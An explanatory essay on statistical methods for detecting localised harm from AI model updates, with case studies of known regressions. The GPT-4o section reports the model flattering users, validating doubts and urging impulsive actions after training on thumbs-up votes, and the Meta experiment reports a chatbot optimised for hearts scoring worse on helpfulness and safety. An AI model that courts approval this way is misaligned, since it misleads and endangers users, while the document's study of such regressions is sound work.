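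The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer prompts than Bonferroni when an update harms several groups. If it flags eight of the 50 languages, its threshold is 0.05 × 8/50 = 0.008, and 80% power requires about 264 prompts per language. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) favours false discovery rate control for subgroups in A/B tests because Bonferroni misses too many real effects. But if the update harmed only one language, the procedure would have little advantage over Bonferroni.

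### What each kind of test misses

Kim and colleagues describe two lines of research on uneven effects. They study the distribution of individual effects, while the other line estimates average effects for groups with known characteristics. Each approach can find harm that the other misses.

Suppose an A/B test of an update has 4,000 users, 400 of whom write in Swahili. The update lowers every Swahili speaker's score by 0.3 standard deviations and raises everyone else's by 0.1. With 200 Swahili speakers on each system, the standard error of their average change is 0.1, so a one-sided test of that group has 91% power at the 5% level. If Swahili is one of 50 languages tested and the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction, the power falls to 46%.

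A Stephenson test of all 4,000 users would miss this harm with any subset size. If scores under the old system have the same normal distribution in every language, fewer users score below any given cut-off under the new system than under the old one, down to about five standard deviations below the old average, and almost nobody scores lower than that.

Suppose that in every language, as in the earlier example, 5% of users fall to the bottom and the others gain a quarter of a standard deviation. If the average still rises in every language, comparing languages will not reveal the harm. A Stephenson test with s = 60 would have an even chance of detecting it with 160 users.

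An evaluator can also run a Stephenson test within each language, but this requires more harmed users. With 50 languages, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001. To reach it, about ten harmed users on the new system, instead of five, must have the worst scores in their language, because (1/2)^10 is just below 0.001.

Even a correct finding about a group says little about its members. Duan and colleagues give the example of a treatment that seems to benefit women under 40 but actually benefits only those aged 18 to 20, a tenth of the group. They propose a method for naming individuals, which would work as follows if an evaluator reversed the signs to look for harm:

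1. Predict each user's score from information such as language and past use, without looking at which system the user had.
2. Count a user as evidence of harm if the score was below the prediction with the new system, or above it with the old one. A user whom the update didn't affect is equally likely to count for or against harm.
3. Start with everyone as a candidate and remove the users who seem least likely to have been harmed. The analyst sees which system a user had only after removing that user.
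4. Stop when (A + 1)/H is no higher than the chosen false discovery rate, where H is the number of remaining candidates who count as evidence of harm and A is the number who count against it. Report the H users.

With a limit of 10%, the method can't report fewer than ten users, so the five low scorers in the 40-user example would not be enough. In a simulation of 1,000 people, the method found most of those who benefited, about half of whom had not received the treatment. But the method works only if the known characteristics help predict who was affected.

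### Fixed orders and closed testing

An evaluator who can rank the languages in advance may not need a correction. They test each language at the full 5% level in that order and stop at the first non-significant result. A false alarm can occur only if the test flags the first unharmed language on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses this method, called gatekeeping, to compare a proposed medical system with each earlier version, from oldest to newest.

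Testing the six languages above in the order Swahili, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, French would flag the first five, whereas Holm's procedure would flag two. Testing French first would flag none. A fixed order is therefore a good choice only when earlier evidence, such as losses in the same languages after previous updates, shows where harm is likely.

Closed testing doesn't require an order. The evaluator chooses a test for sets of languages and flags a language only if that test rejects "no harm" for every set containing that language. Flagging any unharmed language therefore requires rejecting "no harm" for the set of all unharmed languages, which happens at most 5% of the time. If Bonferroni is the test for each set, closed testing is the same as Holm's procedure.

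Another test is Fisher's method, which combines k independent p-values into −2 times the sum of their logarithms and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Kübler and colleagues compared three ways of combining benchmarks in simulations. Pooling all the answers had the most power when a loss affected every benchmark, testing the largest drop had the most power when a loss affected only one, and Fisher's method was a compromise between the two.

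Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.00003 for all six languages together. Closed testing then flags Swahili and Hindi. It doesn't flag Arabic, because the p-value for Arabic and French together is 0.083.

Closed testing also lets the evaluator be 95% confident that the update harmed at least four of the six languages, although only Swahili and Hindi can be named. The p-value is below 0.05 for every set of three or more of these languages, so at most two can be unharmed. This result resembles the rank tests' lower bounds on the number of harmed users. It requires separate prompts for each language. If all the prompts were translations of the same questions, the p-values would not be independent and Fisher's method could give false alarms.

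The number of sets doubles with each added language, but software doesn't have to check them all. According to *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023), sorting the p-values first reduces the work for n hypotheses to at most n² calculations, or 2,500 for 50 languages. Closed testing also works with overlapping groups. *A powerful approach to the study of moderate effect modification* (2017) used it in an observational study to reject "no effect" in six groups, including women and people who were not poor.

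### Groups found by searching the data

The harmed group may be one that nobody defined in advance. An error slice is a group of similar examples on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task of discovering one as finding a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set amount and whose members are similar enough that a person can interpret the group. The search needs data that the model was not trained on, because models make few mistakes on their training data.

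In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They took about 80 million words from web pages, code, books and other sources. They represented each word by 768 numbers that describe its meaning and context, plus the probability that each model gave it. A neural network broke these representations into 3,000 recurring features. They kept the features on which the models differed greatly and had another language model describe what the words in each feature had in common.

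The method found very specific groups, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were", and differences between models with almost the same average performance. Tjuatja and Neubig treat the results as hypotheses for further tests. This caution is justified because the method used the model probabilities to help define the groups, then measured the differences on the same words.

Some searches also need people to check which errors belong together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced this work in tests on toxic comments by asking people to label the examples whose group was most uncertain. For several groups, they needed only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

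The group with the largest measured loss nearly always looks worse than it is, because picking the largest loss tends to pick groups whose scores were also lowered by chance. Suppose that an update changes nothing in 50 languages and the evaluator runs 155 prompts in each. The worst language will appear to lose about 0.18 standard deviations on average, almost as much as the real loss of 0.2 in the earlier calculation. With 1,000 groups of the same size, the worst will appear to lose about 0.26.

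*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties, using LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. In the first part of the data, the error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of the properties. Only one difference was larger than almost all of those in shuffled data, and it fell from 36 points in the first part to 5 points in the rest.

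### Confirmation on fresh data

As with single prompts, the simplest remedy is to retest the suspected group on data that the search did not use. The correction for multiple testing then depends only on how many groups the evaluator retests, not on how many the search examined.

The second sample should be large enough to detect the smallest loss that matters, not just the apparent loss from the search. An evaluator who planned for an apparent loss of 0.4 standard deviations would collect 39 fresh prompts. If the true loss were 0.2, the test would have only a 35% chance of detecting it, so the evaluator would probably dismiss a real harm.

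Repantis and colleagues measured how well confirmation works by shuffling the errors so that every reported pattern was false. With a Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 10%, 4.6% of simulated LongBench audits found at least one false pattern in the first part of the data, and 1.4% still reported one after checking against the rest. For their own method, which uses shuffled data to set the threshold, these figures were 23% and 8.5%.

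The audits were too small to find moderate differences reliably. With 80 examples for the search and 80 for confirmation, the method would confirm a true difference of 15 percentage points about 9% of the time. It reached 80% power only for differences of 36 to 37 points. An empty list from a search of this size is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe.

When fresh data are scarce, an evaluator can use the same data for both purposes by rotating them. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum.

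Sunaryono tested this on conventional prediction models, including some for clinical use. When developers accepted any update that raised the validation score, between 12.5% and 25.6% of those updates were no better than the old model on separate data. For gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. The rotating method reduced the overall share to at most 1.7%. The same rotation could also find and test harmed groups, but each round might find a different group, which would make the combined result hard to interpret.

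In an A/B test, the evaluator should define groups by characteristics users had before the experiment. "Users who sent few messages during the test" is an unsuitable group, because the new system may have changed how many messages people sent.

### Repeated releases

Correcting for tests on 50 languages limits false alarms within one release, but not over a year of releases. If a company tests 20 harmless updates and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

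If the company knows that it will release 20 updates, it can keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5% by testing each update at the 0.25% level. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a scheme for an unlimited number of releases, in which the level for release k is proportional to 1/k². With the same 5% total, the first release is tested at about 3%, the second at 0.8% and the twentieth at 0.008%. To detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in one group with 80% power, the twentieth release would need about 535 prompts, compared with 333 under the equal split and 155 without any correction.

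Such a strict limit is often not worthwhile, because stricter thresholds make every real harm harder to detect. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average. If a false alarm takes engineers a day to check, one per 20 releases is a small burden.

Repeated releases also create the opposite danger, that small losses accumulate. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. They simulated a series of updates to a medical classifier. The updates alternated between lowering accuracy for sick patients and lowering it for healthy ones, each time by 2.5 percentage points, while raising accuracy for the other group by 1.25. Every update looked acceptable because the rules allowed losses of up to 5 points. But each pair of updates lowered accuracy for both groups by 1.25 points, so 20 updates would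 lower it by 12.5.

A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version allowed this decline, while policies that compared each update with every previously approved version prevented it. An evaluator of language models could likewise keep an old version as a fixed reference for each language.

### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

All the corrections so far make false alarms rarer, but they also make it easier for a harmful update to pass. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show the risk of releasing every update for which the tests detect no harm. Suppose a company tolerates a loss of 0.05 in any group, the true loss in one group is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.10. The update would pass a test for harm 56% of the time.

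The alternative is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the tolerated amount. It would pass the same update less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 groups, one of which had a loss slightly over the limit, the rule that blocks an update only when harm is detected released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The difference is this large partly because the loss was barely over the limit and because a Bonferroni correction for 32 groups made harm even harder to detect.

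Non-inferiority tests need no Bonferroni correction if the update must pass in every group. A harmful update would have to pass the test for the group it harmed, which happens at most 5% of the time. But as Schultzberg and colleagues explain, each test needs more power than the overall decision, because a harmless update can fail any one of them by chance. For a harmless update to pass in all 50 languages 80% of the time, each language's test needs up to 99.6% power. With a tolerated loss of 0.2 standard deviations, that takes about 462 prompts per language, more than the 387 needed to detect a loss of that size.

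Small groups can make such proof impossible. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit. It rejected every proposed update, even in a series where further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%.

Comparing the two systems' answers can sometimes greatly reduce the number of labels the proof needs. If both systems give the same answer to 99% of the Swahili prompts, at most 1% can have changed from right to wrong, and nobody has to label any answers to establish this. When the systems disagree more often, Balachandran has people label only the disagreements. In a large set of tests on classifiers, this took a median of 327 labels instead of 2,906. The method doesn't work for open-ended text, where two good answers rarely match.

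A useful update should also change many answers, so *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare before training which kinds of input the update should affect, and then measure how often answers change on other kinds of input.

### When the two errors have different costs

An evaluator who can estimate the costs of a missed harm and a needless delay can calculate a better threshold than the conventional 5%. Suppose that one update in ten lowers the quality of Swahili answers by 0.2 standard deviations and the rest leave it unchanged. With 155 prompts, a real loss averages d = 2.49 standard errors. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

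d/2 + ln(k)/d,

where k is the share of harmless updates times the cost of a delay, divided by the share of harmful updates times the cost of a missed harm.

| Cost of a missed harm, in delays | Best threshold (standard errors) | Harmless updates flagged | Harmful updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 1.7% | 36% |
| 3.3 | 1.645 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 18% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 39% | 1% |

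The conventional threshold is therefore best if a missed harm is about three times as bad as a delay. That ratio might be right for slightly worse film recommendations, but not for wrong medical advice. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad, the evaluator should act on evidence that most researchers would call non-significant. More data reduce both false alarms and missed harms. With 387 prompts and the same ratio, the best threshold flags 4% of harmless updates and misses 1.5% of harmful ones.

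A loose threshold does little harm if an alarm only leads to another test. Suppose that an update harms one of 50 languages by 0.2 standard deviations. The evaluator runs 155 prompts in each language and flags those with a loss of at least 0.92 standard errors, which will be about ten. The evaluator then tests each of the ten on about 326 fresh prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The two stages together have about 80% power and use about 11,000 prompts, while a single test of all 50 languages would need 19,350 for the same power. About nine of the flagged languages are unharmed, but each of these false alarms only requires 326 extra prompts and doesn't delay the release.

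## Would these tests have caught known AI regressions?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three incidents in which their products got worse for users and the companies' checks did not reveal it in time. A Stephenson test would probably not have caught any of them with the data that the companies describe. The problem was usually what the companies measured, or on whom, rather than which statistic they used.

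### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It was clearly more sycophantic, or too eager to please, than the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

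Before the launch, OpenAI evaluated the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well.

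A rank test of the same votes could not have changed that conclusion. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The old system advises against it and gets a thumbs-down, while the new one encourages the user to stop and gets a thumbs-up. This user's individual effect, measured by votes, is positive, so a Stephenson test for harm would give the user little or no weight at any subset size, and a test for gains would count the user as evidence of improvement.

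The votes counted in the A/B test were especially unsuitable here because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win votes of that kind. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Users may like an answer when they rate it but regret following it a month later.

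A grader could instead have scored conversations from both groups for sycophancy. But the change was broad enough for OpenAI to recognise within about two days of the full release, so the average sycophancy score would probably have risen. A Stephenson test would have improved on comparing averages only if most conversations had changed slightly in tone and a few, such as those with people in a crisis, had become much worse.

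Meta researchers produced a similar conflict between measures in a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly the training rewarded answers likely to receive a heart emoji, then randomly assigned Meta AI users to them. The version with the strongest reward received 28% more hearts than the baseline, and the moderate version 9.7% more, but both scored lower than the baseline on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. They also found that rewarding hearts too strongly could make a model end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

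This experiment had random assignment and a large enough sample, with at least a million prompts per version. But users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, which leaves nearly all the messages in every group tied. Even with perfect data on hearts, a rank test could show only that some users gave fewer of them.

### Claude, August and September 2025

The next incident involved faulty infrastructure rather than a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16%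 of Sonnet 4 requests.

The other two bugs came from changes in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the software miss the most probable next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic reports no gain in average quality alongside these losses, so this was not a localised regression. The average was instead uninformative because the first bug initially affected so few requests. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

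If Anthropic had randomly assigned requests to the old and new set-ups and scored the answers, it would have needed 625 requests on the new set-up to expect five bad answers at a rate of 0.8%. Five is about the minimum for a significant result from a balanced rank test at the 5% level. The chance of getting at least five would have been 56% with 625 requests and 90% with 1,000. In the worst hour, 31 requests would have been enough to expect five.

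These numbers are for the case where every affected answer is worse than every other answer. If another 2% of answers are just as bad whatever the set-up, a Stephenson test with a subset size of about 50 would need roughly 5,000 requests, half on each set-up, for a 50% chance of detecting the extra 0.8%.

Counting requests also understates how many people had a problem. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A random sample of 17 users would include about five of them. But a test of users' average scores could miss those who had only one or two bad answers.

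Some users fared much worse because the routing was "sticky": after the wrong server had answered one request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Suppose that 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% of all requests, or 400, go to the wrong server. The same 400 errors could fall in very different ways:

| | Errors strike at random | Perfectly sticky routing |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one error | about 330 | 8 |
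| Errors for a typical affected user | 1 | 50 |

With perfectly sticky routing, users are the better unit, because all 400 errors affected only eight people. A Stephenson test with a large subset size, applied to users' average scores, suits that pattern, but the new set-up would need 625 users to include five affected ones on average.

A valid test would also have required random assignment of those users. In the actual incident, server load and earlier routing influenced which requests went wrong. Anthropic releases changes to small "canary" groups first, and a randomly chosen canary group could serve as one arm of an A/B test. However, a test in early August would have run while the bug's rate was 0.8%, before the later traffic change made it much worse. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which would have made those conversations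 harder to score.

OpenAI found similarly small faults in its programming tool, Codex, after complaints in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the main product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a problem. The team found no single large cause, but they did find a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so an evaluator would need at least 2,000 sessions to expect five affected ones. The team also ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware, which is a test of groups defined in advance. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them.

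### Why comparing ratings before and after a change is unreliable

When every user gets a change at once, a company can still compare ratings from the weeks before and after it. But those ratings are grouped by date rather than at random, so the users, their tasks and their standards may all have changed between the two periods.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how much standards can shift. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The data contained 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" received 17.1% of these votes on average, but its share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

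Voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow over time became harsher, and 2024 newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote than 2023 newcomers had been. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts did not remove the rise. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people became less satisfied with both answers without changing their minds about which was better.

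A drift of this size could easily be mistaken for a regression. If a company collected 2,700 votes on an unchanged system in each of two consecutive months, a one-sided test at the 5% level would show a decline about half the time. With 27,000 votes a month, it would nearly always show one. A randomisation test would not solve the problem, because it would shuffle ratings between months as if they had been assigned to those months at random.

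The remedy is a comparison group from the same period. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate each month's drift, the average trend for a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A company could create a similar comparison group by keeping a few randomly chosen users on the old system.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

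| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Slightly lower quality |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption of work | No problem found |
| Word limits in the model's instructions | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | No loss found |

Anthropic knew about the loss from the first change and accepted it. With less reasoning, the model did slightly worse on internal tests but responded much faster on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the decision after users objected and said they preferred higher quality by default.

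A Stephenson test could have been useful here because a slight average loss might mean a small loss on every task or a large loss on a few difficult ones. The second would be a stronger argument against the change. A satisfaction score that counted both speed and quality might even have risen on average while falling for people with difficult tasks. Anthropic's account contains no task-level scores, so we can't tell how the losses were distributed.

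The second change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after a long pause. A bug made the software delete reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions.

The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. A benchmark that runs every task without a pause contains no affected sessions, so no statistic calculated from it can detect the bug. An A/B test on real users would have included some affected sessions.

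The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final answer, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the word limits had caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

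An ordinary average showed this drop once the evaluation included the right tasks. The evaluation also has to be large enough. If the drop was 3 percentage points and 10% of tasks flipped between success and failure, a paired comparison would need about 680 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Anthropic introduced the word limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, which could also have made their harm harder to detect. Suppose the new model raised everyone's score by 5 points and the word limits lowered it by 3. Everyone would score 2 points higher than before, and no test of the combined update, including a Stephenson test, would find any harm. To find the 3-point loss, an evaluator has to run the new model with and without the word limits, as Anthropic eventually did.

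The three changes also affected different parts of the traffic at different times. To Anthropic, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

### Four ways to miss a regression

An evaluation can miss a harm for several reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy:

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
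|---|---|---|
| It measures the wrong outcome | Votes that rewarded GPT-4o's agreeable answers | Score sycophancy directly |
| It does not sample the affected units | Claude Code sessions with long pauses | Include those sessions |
| It has no randomised comparison | Complaints about Claude before and after a change | Keep a random group on the old system |
| Its statistic is insensitive to the worst scores | None of these incidents, as far as the accounts show | Use a Stephenson test or another test for extreme losses |

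A rank statistic fixes only the last of these problems. It takes the scores, the sample and the assignment as given, so it can't correct a mistake in any of them.

One incident can involve several problems. Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 did not reproduce the conditions on the faulty servers, and user reports had no comparison group. The bugs on those servers still come closest to the last row of the table, because they worsened the responses to only a small share of requests. With random assignment and a quality score for each user, a Stephenson test might have detected them earlier.

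The reduced reasoning in Claude Code doesn't fit any of these rows. Anthropic measured the loss in quality and judged that shorter waits were worth it. With a more sensitive test, Anthropic would still have had to weigh quality against waiting time.

### The search for a clearer case

No published case appears to have everything needed to show convincingly that these tests would have caught a known regression. Such a case would need an update that raised the average score, random assignment or paired answers, a graded score for every user or prompt, and independent evidence that the update harmed a particular group.

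OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a fairly close example of a model that is better on average but worse on some prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks for clinicians, up from 32.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and made fewer factual errors. But on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's content rules fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. Both falls were statistically significant in an exact McNemar test.

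But the gains and losses came from different tests. Across the eight categories of difficult prompts, the simple average fell from 90.1% to 85.7%, so the losses were visible in the average. The categories describe prompts rather than users, and OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards it applies in ChatGPT. Each answer either complied or did not, so a Stephenson test would add nothing to McNemar's.

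*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English sentences into other languages and back, and its results include a possible regression in a single language. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the average score on the hardest sentences rose from 0.77 to 0.78, while the Kyrgyz score fell from 0.69 to 0.63. But the hard set has only 50 sentences per language. If the changes in sentence scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the Kyrgyz fall would be about 2.1 standard errors. The worst of 29 languages would appear to fall by about 2 standard errors even if the update had changed nothing. The test sentences are private, so outsiders can't check the result sentence by sentence.

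The best-documented effect on a particular user group is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later analysis found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The word was therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in their responses as in others. OpenAI found the source by comparing user settings, after users had complained about the model's manner and a researcher had asked for mentions of goblins to be counted.

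The value of Stephenson statistics for deployed AI systems is therefore untested. Companies probably already have suitable data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests for every update of a production chatbot, with users randomly assigned to the new or current model. The developers calculate average engagement for each unit but report only the percentage change in the group mean. They could rank the individual averages without running a new experiment, although engagement has the same weakness as thumbs-up votes, because people may spend more time with a system that is bad for them.
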